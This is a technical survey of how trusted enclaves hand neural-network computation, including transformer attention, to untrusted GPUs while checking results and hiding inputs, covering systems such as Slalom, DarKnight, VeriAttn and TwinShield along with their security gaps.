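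Slalom therefore computes the correction terms in the offline phase, so the enclave still does this work, but earlier. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues pointed out in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024) that the two phases together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. In VGG16, the linear layers are about 98.5% of the computation, and the enclave has to compute all of them offline. The online phase, with masks and checks, takes about another 9% of the time the enclave would need to run the network by itself. Each image therefore takes an estimated 8% more enclave time than it would without the GPU.

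When a service's requests come in bursts, the enclave can prepare masks during quiet hours and then answer about ten times faster than it otherwise could. If a burst uses up the masks, the enclave has to stop and prepare more. Bruhns and colleagues add that the GPU, the faster of the two processors, sits idle throughout the offline phase, when the enclave prepares masks.

An enclave with plenty of memory can do somewhat better than this estimate by multiplying hundreds of masks by W together, which lets it read each weight once per batch. This should help most with language models, where a processor that generates one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory.

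The enclave's correction terms also need storage, with one term for every number that a weight matrix produces. In each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, seven weight matrices produce 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096 + 14,336 + 14,336 + 4,096 = 43,008 numbers per token. Over 32 layers, that is about 1.38 million numbers, or 5.5 MB at four bytes each. The final step, which scores 128,256 possible next tokens, adds 0.5 MB. The correction terms for about 2,700 tokens of prompt and reply therefore take up as much space as the model's 16 GB of weights. For VGG16, they take up about 54 MB per image.

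Slalom keeps this material outside the enclave, in the host's memory or on its disk, so the enclave has to encrypt it. A host that could read rW could subtract it from the GPU's answer to get xW, and could often work out x from that. The enclave encrypts with AES-GCM, which also attaches an authentication tag, so it can detect whether the host has altered a stored term. The enclave must also keep track of which masks it has used. If the host could restart it from an old saved state, the enclave might send two different inputs under the same mask.

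### What Slalom's private mode gained

The table gives Tramèr and Boneh's speedups over a baseline that runs everything in the enclave. The figures cover only the online phase.

| Network | Checks only | Masks only | Masks and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, modified version | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Masking slows inference more than checking does. For every layer, the enclave has to generate the mask, add it, fetch and decrypt the correction term, and subtract it. These steps require more reading and writing in protected memory. The enclave and the GPU also have to exchange data after each layer, whereas with checks alone, the GPU can run the whole network and the enclave can verify the layers afterwards. Even on the same processor outside the SGX enclave, adding masks to the checks cut the speedup from 19.5 to 8.1 for VGG16 and from 8.9 to 3.9 for MobileNet.

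Tramèr and Boneh also report private speedups of 4.4 to 9.0 for the ResNets, but these came from a preliminary implementation without properly constructed correction terms. It performed all the necessary operations, so the timings are informative, but it was not a working private system. Bruhns and colleagues found a related shortcut in Slalom's published code, which computes the correction terms outside the enclave. This is "obviously insecure", according to a comment in the code. The shortcut doesn't affect the online speeds, but it means Slalom's results include no measurement of the offline phase inside an enclave.

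### DarKnight: mixing a batch of inputs

Precomputed correction terms are no use in training, because W changes after every batch. Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *DarKnight*, avoid them by having the GPUs compute rW along with everything else. The enclave takes K inputs and one random vector r, and forms K + 1 mixtures:

m(i) = a(i,1)·x(1) + … + a(i,K)·x(K) + a(i,K+1)·r, for i = 1, …, K + 1

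The coefficients form a secret square matrix A, which the enclave draws anew for each batch. The enclave sends each mixture to a different GPU, which multiplies it by W. If X is the matrix whose rows are the K inputs and r, the GPUs together return AXW. The enclave multiplies this by the inverse of A to get XW. The first K rows of XW are the products for the K inputs, and the enclave discards the last row, rW.

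In the running example with K = 1, the first GPU receives x + r = (55, 76) and the second receives x + 2r = (105, 146), which is (4, 45) modulo 101. The GPUs return (81, 10) and (38, 87). Twice the first mixture minus the second is x, so the enclave computes 2·(81, 10) − (38, 87) = (124, −67), which is (23, 34) modulo 101.

The GPUs compute K + 1 products for K inputs, so with K = 4 they do 25% more work. The enclave mixes the inputs and unmixes the outputs, which for K = 4 takes about six multiplications per input value and five per output value. This is little for a layer that uses each value thousands of times. The values are integers modulo 2²⁵ − 39.

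A single GPU learns nothing, because its mixture contains a nonzero multiple of r and so is uniformly random. But GPUs that pool their mixtures can cancel the noise. To tolerate M colluding GPUs, the enclave uses M noise vectors and K + M mixtures, and the noise in any M mixtures must be independent. Hashemi and colleagues infer this from the full rank of the matrix of noise coefficients, but two GPUs could still receive the same combination of noise even when the matrix has full rank. This will rarely happen with random coefficients modulo such a large prime, and the enclave can test for it before sending anything.

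To detect errors, DarKnight's enclave sends out one more mixture than it needs, solves for the answers from two different sets of equations, and compares the results. This takes at least K + M + 1 GPUs, where K is the number of inputs in a batch and M is the number of colluding GPUs the design can withstand. A batch of four inputs therefore needs six GPUs if none of them collude (M = 1, since each GPU still sees its own data) and eight if three might (M = 3).

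This check tests whether the GPUs' results are consistent with one another, but not whether the GPUs used the correct W. If they all multiplied by the same altered matrix, the equations would still agree, and the enclave would accept the wrong answers. Freivalds' check would catch this, because the enclave computes Ws from the correct weights. Hashemi and colleagues therefore claim only that their check detects wrong answers when at most K′ − 1 GPUs misbehave.

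Hashemi and colleagues also state that DarKnight has no provable privacy if all the GPUs collude. A host that controls everything outside the enclave can read the memory of every GPU in the server, which has the same effect as collusion. Hashemi and colleagues assume a weaker adversary who has compromised some of a provider's machines, and they suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different providers. The data for every layer would then cross a network. In their training tests, which emulated a link of 40 gigabits a second between the enclave and each GPU, communication already took 20 to 26% of the time.

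For inference on VGG16, DarKnight with K = 4 was 15 times faster than an SGX enclave alone and 30% faster than Slalom without checks. With K = 3 and the redundant mixture, it was about 13 times faster than the enclave and 1.45 times faster than Slalom with checks. The comparison with Slalom understates DarKnight's advantage, because Slalom's figures leave out its offline phase and DarKnight has none. Batches of more than four images ran slower because they did not fit in SGX's protected memory.

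In training, DarKnight with three GPUs was over 8 times faster than the enclave alone for VGG16, 4.2 times faster for the 50-layer ResNet and 2.2 times faster for MobileNetV2. Three unprotected GPUs were 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight. Training accuracy on a small image dataset fell by less than one percentage point.

The privacy argument is weaker for training than for inference. To compute the weight updates, the GPUs receive unmasked error signals, which show how each layer's output should change. Hashemi and colleagues say these signals contain no sensitive information about the inputs. But where a network replaces negative numbers with zero, the error signal is also zero, so the GPUs can see which values were negative for each training example. The updates can also leak information about the training data. DarKnight reduces this leak by adding up the updates from many examples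 before releasing the total.

### Masks from public vectors

Bruhns and colleagues keep Slalom's online phase and try to reduce the enclave's work in the offline phase. In their protocol, Carnival, the GPU generates n random vectors, multiplies each by W, and gives the vectors and products to the enclave. The vectors and products are not secret. For each new mask r, the enclave secretly picks a random subset of the vectors and adds them up to get r. It adds up the corresponding products to get rW, so it never has to multiply by W.

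Finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is believed to be hard for well-chosen sizes. Based on the best known attack, Bruhns and colleagues calculate that 453 vectors give 128-bit security, the usual standard. A mask then takes about 226 additions per entry. For a Llama layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the mask and its correction term together take about 4.2 million additions, while computing rW directly takes 58.7 million multiplications.

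Bruhns and colleagues estimate an overall speedup of 2.2 to 11 times, but they did not time the whole protocol. They found that an Nvidia H100 multiplies matrices 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than an SGX enclave, and divided those figures by 453. They also overstate the soundness of their integrity check, which uses Freivalds' check with vectors of zeros and ones. They count 20 repetitions as 40 bits of soundness, but 20 repetitions give only 20 bits, because each entry has two possible values and so each repetition halves the chance of accepting an error.

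The more serious problem is privacy. Merbaum and colleagues showed in 2026 that Carnival's masks leak information about the input whenever there are fewer public vectors than entries in the input. Every mask is a sum of the public vectors, so it can hide the input only in the directions that those vectors cover. Suppose the only public vector in the running example were (50, 70). Then 7a − 5b is zero for every possible mask (a, b), so adding a mask to the input doesn't change this quantity. The host sees (55, 76) and computes 7·55 − 5·76 = 5, which is also the value for the real input, 7·5 − 5·6 = 5. The host has therefore learned a fact about x without finding out which mask the enclave used.

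With 453 public vectors and an input of 4,096 entries, the host learns 3,643 independent facts of this kind, almost enough to determine the input. The host doesn't need to find the subset, which may be as hard as Bruhns and colleagues assumed. The theorem behind their proof concerns sums of single numbers modulo a very large p, and it does not carry over to long vectors. Adding more public vectors doesn't help, because covering every direction takes as many vectors as the input has entries, and adding them up is then about as much work as computing rW. Keeping the vectors secret doesn't help either if the set is small and fixed, as Saini and colleagues have shown.

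### Masks that leave no direction uncovered

*Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) repairs the idea with a small change. It also builds each mask from public vectors with known products, but it multiplies the vectors by random numbers and then adds random values to a few randomly chosen entries of the mask. These additions take the mask out of the space that the public vectors span, and the host doesn't know which entries changed. The enclave can still compute the correction term with little computation, because each changed entry involves only one row of W. The method's security depends on learning parity with noise (LPN), a standard assumption in cryptography that such slightly altered combinations look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret choices.

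In this form the number of public vectors has to be a sizeable fraction of the input's length, which limits the saving. When W is public, Braverman and Newman recommend a variant in which the enclave combines only a few vectors from a public list large enough to cover every direction. Merbaum and colleagues use this approach in Maverick, with at least about three times as many public vectors as the input has entries. By their formula, an input of 4,096 entries would need a combination of roughly 160 vectors, each with its own random multiplier. The correction term then takes about 160 multiplications per output instead of 4,096.

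This avoids computing a full product for each mask, but the stored products take up about three times as much space as W, or more, although they are public and can be reused for any number of inputs. The security of the masks also depends on the assumption that this particular list of vectors is safe to use. Merbaum and colleagues' choice resists a broad class of known attacks, but its security remains a conjecture and has had far less scrutiny than that of AES.

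Merbaum and colleagues tested the private mode using a trusted Nvidia H200 GPU, instead of a slow enclave, to hand work to an untrusted GPU. With the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B, the private mode generated text 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, a system that also hides the model but does not check the results. The trusted GPU took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, compared with 43 in MOSAIC. These times exclude making Maverick's masks, which was done in advance, whereas MOSAIC makes its masks during the request. Part of Maverick's advantage therefore comes from moving work offline, as in Slalom.

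The enclave can also choose a large batch of masks that it can multiply quickly. A trapdoored matrix looks random to outsiders, but anyone who knows its secret structure can multiply by it quickly. If the enclave uses the rows of such a matrix as its masks, it can compute all their correction terms together with a small fraction of the usual computation, though it still has to store them. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) studies one such matrix, built from a sequence of simple reversible steps. Ideally, multiplying by an n × n matrix of this kind would take only a small multiple of n operations instead of n², but nobody has proved that so few steps are enough to make the matrix look random.

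### What the host can still see

Masks hide the values in a message but not its size, its timing or the fact that the enclave sent it. This hardly matters for an image classifier, because every image has the same dimensions and passes through the same layers, and so produces the same traffic pattern.

Language models reveal more, because the amount of traffic depends on the text. The enclave sends a new round of messages for every token it generates, so the host can count the tokens in the prompt and in the reply. For some questions, knowing whether the reply is one word or a long explanation is enough to guess the answer. The formal guarantee therefore covers only inputs that lead to the same pattern of messages. The enclave could pad every prompt and reply to a fixed length, but each dummy token would take as much time and use as many correction terms as a real one.

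In a mixture-of-experts language model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative sets of weights, selected according to the token. If the enclave has the GPU multiply by only those sets, the host can see which sets were selected. To hide the selection, the enclave would have to request the products for all the sets, which would lose most of the computational savings of such a model.

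Timing can leak information as well. The host can measure how long the enclave takes between receiving one product and sending the next masked input. The non-linear operations and any rounding or rescaling therefore have to take the same time whatever numbers they process.

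## What changes when the model is a transformer?

The fast checks and masks described so far rely on work that the enclave does with the weights before any input arrives. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which contain a step called attention that multiplies two matrices. Both matrices come from the user's text, so the enclave cannot do this work in advance for attention.

The other large matrix products in a transformer come from ordinary linear layers, which the enclave can hand over as Slalom does. VeriAttn (Chen and colleagues, June 2026) keeps that arrangement and adds checks for attention, but it protects only integrity. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes TwinShield, an earlier system designed to hide attention's inputs as well.

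### How attention works

Attention lets each token in a text draw on the tokens before it. Three linear layers turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which usually have 64 or 128 numbers each. For a text of L tokens, these form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with L rows and d columns. The model then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K. Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The model divides the scores by √d and ignores those where token j comes after token i.
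2. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives a matrix of exponentials, E, and adds up each row of E to get a total, Z.
3. It computes U = EV and divides each row of U by that row's total. The result for each token is a weighted average of the values.

Softmax turns a token's scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total of the exponentials. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

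A model runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel in every layer. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its reply one token at a time. For each new token it needs only one new query, but it compares that query with every earlier key, so it stores all the keys and values. In LLaMA-3 8B these take up about 0.13 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for 10,000 tokens.

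### Three difficulties

For a 6,000-token prompt, each head's score matrix has 36 million entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrices for 32 heads take 2.3 GB per layer, while the layer's input takes 49 MB. If the GPU computes the matrix products and the enclave computes softmax, as in the older split, the scores have to be sent to the enclave and the attention weights sent back. Moving the full matrices both ways for all 32 layers would take about ten seconds at 15 GB a second, the speed of the link on Chen and colleagues' machine. Doubling the prompt length would quadruple that time.

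Softmax is also slow to compute in an enclave, unlike the simple non-linear operations in VGG16. Xue, Zhao and colleagues found that in a transformer with a 512-token input, softmax took about 64% of the processing time when the GPU handled the linear operations. Exponentials accounted for 92.9% of softmax's time inside the enclave.

Third, the enclave cannot precompute anything about QKᵀ from Q or K. This matters less for checking than for hiding. During the prompt phase, thousands of queries share the same keys, so a fresh Freivalds check still takes far less computation than the product itself. Masking needs a correction term for each product, and here those terms depend on the user's text, so the enclave cannot compute them in advance.

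Attention's share of the work depends on the length of the text. Each new token in LLaMA-3 8B takes about 7.5 billion multiplications by weights, plus about 262,000 in attention for every token already in the text. At 1,000 tokens, attention is about 3% of the total, and an enclave could reasonably compute it itself. At 10,000 tokens it is about 26%, so an enclave that kept attention could run the model at most four times faster by handing everything else to the GPU, counting only multiplications.

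### Freivalds' check with a tolerance

In VeriAttn, the GPU computes the attention scores, the exponentials and the weighted sums. The enclave checks the results and does the final division. Exponentials are real numbers, so the check can't use exact finite-field arithmetic and has to tolerate rounding.

Chen and colleagues use Ji, Mascagni and Li's 2020 variant of Freivalds' check. The enclave draws a secret column w of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. When the GPU returns Û as its answer for EV, the enclave computes E(Vw) and Ûw. It accepts Û if each pair of matching entries in the two results differs by at most a tolerance ε.

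The chance of accepting a wrong answer follows from a basic property of the normal distribution. Let D = Û − EV be the error. Each entry of Dw adds up independent normal numbers, multiplied by the entries in one row of D. It is therefore normal too, and its standard deviation is the length of that row (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Let σ be the length of the longest row. Û passes only if every entry of Dw lies within the tolerance, including the one for the longest row, so the probability of passing is at most

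2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With several independent vectors, the enclave multiplies these probabilities together. The table works out the bound for some sizes of error.

| Length of the longest error row | Passes one check | Passes ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| 3 times the tolerance | 26% | about 1 in 680,000 |
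| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 97 billion |

In a finite field, by contrast, the smallest error is no more likely to pass than the largest.

The check still takes far fewer multiplications than the product. Computing EV takes L²d multiplications, and one repetition of the check takes about L² + 2Ld. During generation, the enclave stores Vw and adds one entry to it for each new token. With 10,000 stored tokens and d = 128, computing the weighted sum takes 1.28 million multiplications, while ten repetitions of the check take about 103,000, which is 12.5 times fewer. Chen and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds for the check and 3.73 milliseconds for the computation, a ratio of 13.8.

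### A test for exponentials

Freivalds' check works only for linear operations, so the exponentials need a different test. That test uses the fact that multiplying powers of e adds their exponents.

Suppose a row has scores x₁, …, xₙ, and the GPU returns y₁, …, yₙ, where each yᵢ should equal e to the power xᵢ. The enclave has secret whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ between 1 and N. If the GPU is honest, raising each yᵢ to the power aᵢ and multiplying the results gives e to the power a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

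log(y₁^a₁ · … · yₙ^aₙ) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

The enclave computes the difference R between the two sides and accepts if R is close enough to zero. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 with secret numbers 1, 3 and 2, the product is 7.389 · 2.718³ · 1² = 148.4. Its logarithm is 5, and the weighted sum is 1·2 + 3·1 + 2·0 = 5. If the GPU raised the second value by 1%, R would be about 0.03.

This takes one logarithm per row instead of one exponential per score. The enclave doesn't need the scores either. Each score in a row is the dot product of the same query q with a different key, divided by √d, so the weighted sum of the scores equals q · (a₁k₁ + … + aₙkₙ) / √d. The test therefore checks both the scores and the exponentials. The product can grow too large or too small for the computer's number format, so the enclave stores its size separately and rescales as it multiplies.

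A single wrong value always makes R nonzero, because its secret number is never zero. Several wrong values might cancel out, but the chance is at most 1/N, by the argument that proves Freivalds' lemma. With N = 16 and ten independent sets of secret numbers, the chance would be at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, the level that Slalom aims for.

TwinShield had used the same identity a year earlier. Its enclave gives the GPU the weighted sum as one more score to exponentiate, then compares the result with the product. Xue, Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the secret numbers below 3 to save multiplications. That leaves only 1 and 2, so two errors that offset each other would pass half the time. In their speed tests, raising the limit from 2 to 7 reduced the speedup from 7.4 times to 5.3 times.

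VeriAttn's own bound is weaker than it looks because it covers only errors that cancel exactly and errors that leave R clearly too large. It leaves out large errors that nearly cancel, which Chen and colleagues count as rounding noise because R stays within the tolerance. They also multiply R by a random normal number before comparing it with the tolerance, which can let a large R through when the random number is small. The enclave already knows R, so comparing it directly would be simpler and stricter.

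The speed also depends on using one set of secret numbers for all the rows, which lets the enclave keep a running total of the weighted keys. The proof, however, assumes new numbers, drawn after the GPU has committed to its answer. Using new numbers for every row would take as many multiplications as computing the scores. VeriAttn draws its numbers in the offline phase, so, like Slalom, it relies on the enclave to keep them secret.

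### Keeping both processors busy

In the older split, the enclave and the GPU take turns, so each spends much of its time waiting. VeriAttn divides the prompt phase at two levels. The enclave groups the heads into blocks, and while the GPU works on one block, the enclave prepares the next. Within each block, the GPU returns the exponentials a group of rows at a time, and the enclave checks the early rows while the GPU computes later ones. The enclave adds up the row totals itself. When the GPU returns U for the whole block, the enclave checks it against the exponentials it has accepted.

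Preparing a block mostly means copying it. Intel TDX does not let devices read an enclave's private memory, so the enclave first copies data into shared memory at up to 32 GB a second, and the GPU then fetches it at about 15 GB a second. The exponentials still have to reach the enclave, so traffic grows with the square of the prompt's length. But one large matrix now crosses per head instead of two, and other work continues during the transfer. Short prompts run best with few pieces, because each piece adds overhead. Chen and colleagues chose 2 blocks of heads and 16 groups of rows for prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and 8 blocks and 32 groups for those over 3,000.

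During generation, reading the stored keys and values takes the most time. The enclave keeps all of them, and the GPU keeps as many as fit in its memory. In the older split, the enclave has to send the rest over the link again for every new token. If the GPU lacked the entries for 8,000 tokens of LLaMA-3 8B, the enclave would have to send about 1 GB per generated token, which would take about 70 milliseconds. A server processor can read its own memory at up to 500 GB a second, so the enclave can often process these entries faster than it can send them.

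VeriAttn therefore splits the missing entries. The enclave sends a share of them to the GPU and handles the rest itself. Combining the two parts is easy, because U and Z are both sums over the stored tokens:

result = (U from the GPU + U from the enclave) / (Z from the GPU + Z from the enclave)

In a test where the GPU stored nothing permanently, sending 40 to 60% of the entries usually worked best and was up to 1.7 times faster than sending all of them. In normal use, VeriAttn adjusts this share based on which processor has recently been waiting.

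### What VeriAttn gained

Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on a TDX virtual machine with 16 processor cores and an Nvidia H20 GPU, using four models: LLaMA3-3B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi4-14B. The table gives the range of speedups across the models.

| Task | Compared with the older split | Compared with the enclave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 | 3.14–5.19 |
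| Generating 10,000 tokens | 3.86–5.42 | 2.21–3.15 |

During generation, all four models ran slower with the older split than in the enclave alone, without a GPU. When Chen and colleagues timed attention by itself in the prompt phase, it was also slower with the older split. The split still made the prompt phase faster overall because it speeds up the other linear layers.

The generation results depend on an artificial limit of 2,000 tokens on the keys and values that the GPU stores. The H20's 96 GB of memory could hold far more, since LLaMA-3 8B with 10,000 stored tokens needs only about 17 GB. The limit realistically imitates a busy cloud server whose memory is full of other users' text, but VeriAttn's advantage would be smaller for a single user with the whole GPU. Chen and colleagues also did not compare VeriAttn with an unprotected GPU, so the results do not show how much the protection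 slows inference. Their third baseline, a system of cryptographic proofs, took about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn.

### How good is the evidence for the checks?

Checking the results is faster than computing them in the enclave. For a 6,000-token prompt on Qwen3-14B, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while computing the scores and exponentials in the enclave took 2.34 seconds. Checking the weighted sums took 0.036 seconds, while computing them in the enclave took 0.41 seconds. The checking times include ten repetitions of each check.

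To test whether the checks catch cheating, Chen and colleagues altered the GPU's results 1,000 times for each check. The enclave rejected every altered result and accepted all 1,000 honest ones. They had set the tolerance at twice the largest discrepancy seen in honest runs.

However, these errors were easy to catch. Each altered number moved up or down by 1%, or by 0.01 if the number was smaller than 1. A change of 0.01 is large for a small exponential. Lowering 0.001 by that much gives a negative number, which the enclave rejects without running the test. The errors were also random, while a real adversary would choose errors that stay within the tolerance or cancel out. Even for random errors, 1,000 successes show only that the true miss rate is probably below 0.3%, while Slalom's proof gives a miss rate of one in a trillion for any error.

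The main concern is how much harm an adversary could do within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues note that language models cope well with rounding, and all four models in their test of output quality chose the same tokens with VeriAttn as without it. But the GPU was honest in that test. An adversary could add a small error to every head in every layer, choosing the errors together to push the model towards a particular word, and the test does not show whether that would work.

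A tolerance also makes it riskier to reuse a secret vector. An error near the threshold passes for some secret vectors and fails for others, so each verdict reveals more about the vector than it would in exact arithmetic. Drawing a new vector after each rejection would not fully stop the leak, because errors that pass can also reveal information.

### Hiding a product of two secret matrices

VeriAttn shows the GPU the queries, keys and values. Batan Arachchige and colleagues were able to rebuild prompts from intermediate results of this sort, so a private system has to hide them. Suppose the enclave adds a random mask R to Q and another, S, to K. The GPU then returns

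(Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QSᵀ + RKᵀ + RSᵀ

To recover QKᵀ, the enclave has to subtract QSᵀ, RKᵀ and RSᵀ from the GPU's result. It can compute RSᵀ in the offline phase, but QSᵀ and RKᵀ depend on the user's text. Each takes as many multiplications as QKᵀ, so the enclave would do twice the work of computing QKᵀ itself.

Suppose the enclave masks the query (5, 6) by adding (50, 70) and the key (1, 2) by adding (10, 20), in ordinary whole numbers. The true score is 5·1 + 6·2 = 17. The GPU multiplies (55, 76) by (11, 22) and returns 2,277, which is 17 + 170 + 190 + 1,900. The enclave can prepare the 1,900 in advance, but computing the 170 and the 190 takes four multiplications, while computing the 17 directly takes only two.

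Asking the GPU to compute the cross terms too could expose the keys. For QSᵀ, the enclave would send Q + R and S. The GPU already has K + S, so it could subtract S to get the keys.

TwinShield tries to avoid this by disguising the masks. The enclave places a multiple of R, aR, below Q + R, and a multiple of S, bS, below K + S. The numbers a and b are secret, and the enclave shuffles the rows of both tall matrices before sending them. After the GPU has multiplied them, the enclave undoes the shuffling and finds four blocks:

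- (Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ
- b(Q + R)Sᵀ
- aR(K + S)ᵀ
- abRSᵀ

The enclave removes the multipliers by dividing the second block by b, the third by a and the fourth by ab. It then subtracts the second and third blocks from the first and adds the fourth, which gives QKᵀ. In the example, this is 2,277 − 2,070 − 2,090 + 1,900 = 17. The GPU does four times the usual work, while the enclave only scales and adds. The enclave doesn't need to compute a large product in the offline phase either, because the GPU also computes RSᵀ.

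To compute the exponential of each score x, the enclave sends x − r to the GPU, receives e^(x − r), and multiplies it by a stored value of e^r. The enclave still computes one exponential per score, but it does so in the offline phase. With 256 tokens, the offline phase took 5.8 milliseconds and the online phase took 1.3 milliseconds.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues tested TwinShield with SGX and an Nvidia A40 GPU. The table gives the time for one inference, including integrity checks.

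| Model | Enclave alone | Only weight products on the GPU | TwinShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 0.713 s | 0.523 s | 0.188 s |
| BERT (text) | 1.294 s | 0.886 s | 0.216 s |
| CLIP (images and text) | 1.972 s | 1.298 s | 0.363 s |
| LLaMA-7B (text) | 113.4 s | 75.28 s | 18.60 s |

Part of the gain comes from SGX's small memory. TwinShield made BERT 3.8 times faster on the same processor outside SGX, compared with 6 times inside it. The speedup rose to 10.7 times when the inputs were lengthened from 128 to 256 tokens, but it may not keep rising for much longer texts, because TwinShield sends the enclave four blocks the size of the score matrix instead of one. It also needs a stored exponential for every score. For a 6,000-token prompt on LLaMA-3 8B, the exponentials would take about 74 GB, even without those for scores that the model ignores.

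### Does TwinShield's disguise hold?

TwinShield masks linear layers the same way Slalom does, and the same proof covers them. Its scheme for attention has no comparable proof. A one-time pad hides a message only if the pad stays secret, but TwinShield sends the GPU both each masked row and a multiple of that row's mask. It relies on shuffling to hide which rows belong together.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues measure the security of this part of TwinShield by counting how many orders and multipliers an attacker would have to try. They report about 13,471 bits for BERT, although their formula gives about 1,692. Either number would be far more than enough if an attacker had to guess the whole order at once, but an attacker who can test one pair of rows at a time has only about 65,000 ordered pairs to try for 256 rows. Batan Arachchige and colleagues call the scheme "ad hoc and susceptible to algebraic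 attacks".

Xue, Zhao and colleagues draw the masks for the exponentials from the finite field, where scaled values run up to about 65,000. No common number format can hold e⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the 64-bit format stops at about e⁷⁰⁹. Exponentials also do not preserve the wraparound arithmetic that lets field masks hide values perfectly. A working version would need masks from a narrow range of ordinary numbers, which hide less.

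TwinShield's integrity check for QKᵀ also has a gap. The enclave adds a row to Q that is a secret combination of the other rows, then tests whether the same combination of the result's rows matches the extra row's result. This takes two matrix-vector products instead of the three in Freivalds' check, and Xue, Zhao and colleagues found it about 33% faster. But the GPU computes both sides of the comparison, so if it used the same wrong keys for every row, both sides would change together and the enclave would accept the result. The masks do not prevent this, because the GPU also supplies the correction terms. DarKnight's check has the same weakness.

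### SecureInfer: keep the sensitive parts inside

A designer can avoid masking two secret factors by leaving attention in the enclave. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), on-device systems that disguise their weights generally keep in the enclave whatever does not suit outsourcing. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) choose what to keep there based on how useful each part would be to someone copying the model. Their system also runs on the user's device. It protects the weights but does not check the GPU's results.

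SecureInfer's enclave keeps the layers that produce queries, keys and values, the attention products, the large linear layers that follow, and any LoRA adapters (small added matrices that specialise a model for a task). The GPU runs the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and simple operations such as additions and activation functions. This division is nearly the reverse of Slalom's. One-time pads mask the values that pass between the enclave and the GPU.

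Nayan and colleagues tested a LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers on an Nvidia RTX 4090, with 300-token inputs. SecureInfer generated 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 1.81 in the enclave alone and 17.40 on the GPU alone. These speeds are hard to reconcile with the division of work just described. The same processor without protection generated only 2.23 tokens a second, so an enclave that did all the large products could hardly reach 8.44. The GPU probably did much of that work. Nayan and colleagues also write, in their summary of the design, that the GPU does matrix products on encrypted data, and they measured linear layers using most of the GPU's energy.

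The attack test provides little evidence about the partition's security. Nayan and colleagues trained a substitute model on SecureInfer's answers, and its output matched the original's on 56.4% of tokens. But this attack uses only the model's answers, which are the same wherever the model runs. SecureInfer also slightly randomises its outputs, which more likely explains any loss in the substitute's accuracy.

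### Why checking and hiding do not yet combine

Chen and colleagues leave it to future research to build a system that hides attention and also checks it as efficiently as VeriAttn. VeriAttn is fast because the GPU carries out several steps in a row without waiting for the enclave. If masks hid the data during those steps, the enclave would have to remove their effect after the whole chain, but existing masks work for only one product at a time.

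This is hard because of the weighted sum. If masks shift each score by a different amount, they multiply each exponential by a different factor. Once the GPU has used these exponentials to weight and add the values, the enclave cannot remove the factors from the total. Shifting every score in a row by the same amount would avoid this problem, because the common factor would cancel when the enclave divides by Z. But the GPU would still see the differences between the scores, which determine which tokens the model attends to.

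TwinShield avoids this by returning to the enclave after every step, and so brings back the traffic that VeriAttn was built to reduce.

A later system, SpliTEE, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues published in September 2026, improves the masking of language models but does not solve the joint problem. It stays in floating point and adds noise to the inputs of the operations it gives to the GPU. To find how much noise differential privacy requires, Batan Arachchige and colleagues worked out how much these inputs can change from one prompt to another. The enclave later subtracts the noise's effect, much as in Slalom. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as TDX alone and at most 43% faster than a version of Slalom for the same models. An attacker who had trained on noisy examples produced reconstructions that matched the real prompts only slightly better than they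 matched unrelated ones.

SpliTEE assumes an honest GPU, so it does not check the results. Adding a check like VeriAttn's would conflict with the noise, which leaves rounding errors even in results from an honest GPU. The enclave would have to widen its tolerance to accept these errors, which would let a dishonest host alter results by larger amounts without being detected.

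## How do checks and masks combine with disguised weights?

Slalom hides the user's input and checks the GPU's answers, but it gives the GPU the unmodified weight matrix W. This does no harm if the model is public or belongs to the host. A company that runs its own model on somebody else's machine also needs weight obfuscation, in which the GPU gets a transformed matrix W′ that is useless without a secret kept in the enclave.

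A simple way to disguise a weight matrix W is to multiply each column by its own secret number and then put the columns in a secret order. The disguised matrix is W′ = WDΠ, where D holds the secret numbers and Π reorders the columns. Each column of W produces one entry of the output, so the GPU returns the output with its entries scaled and reordered. The enclave can recover the correct output with one move and one division per entry.

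### Why disguised weights need masks

The disguise fails if the host can see a layer's true inputs and outputs. Suppose the host sees, in ordinary whole numbers, that the layer from the running example turns (5, 6) into (23, 34) and (1, 0) into (1, 2). The output (1, 2) is the first row of W. Subtracting five times that row from (23, 34) leaves (18, 24), which is six times the second row, so the second row is (3, 4).

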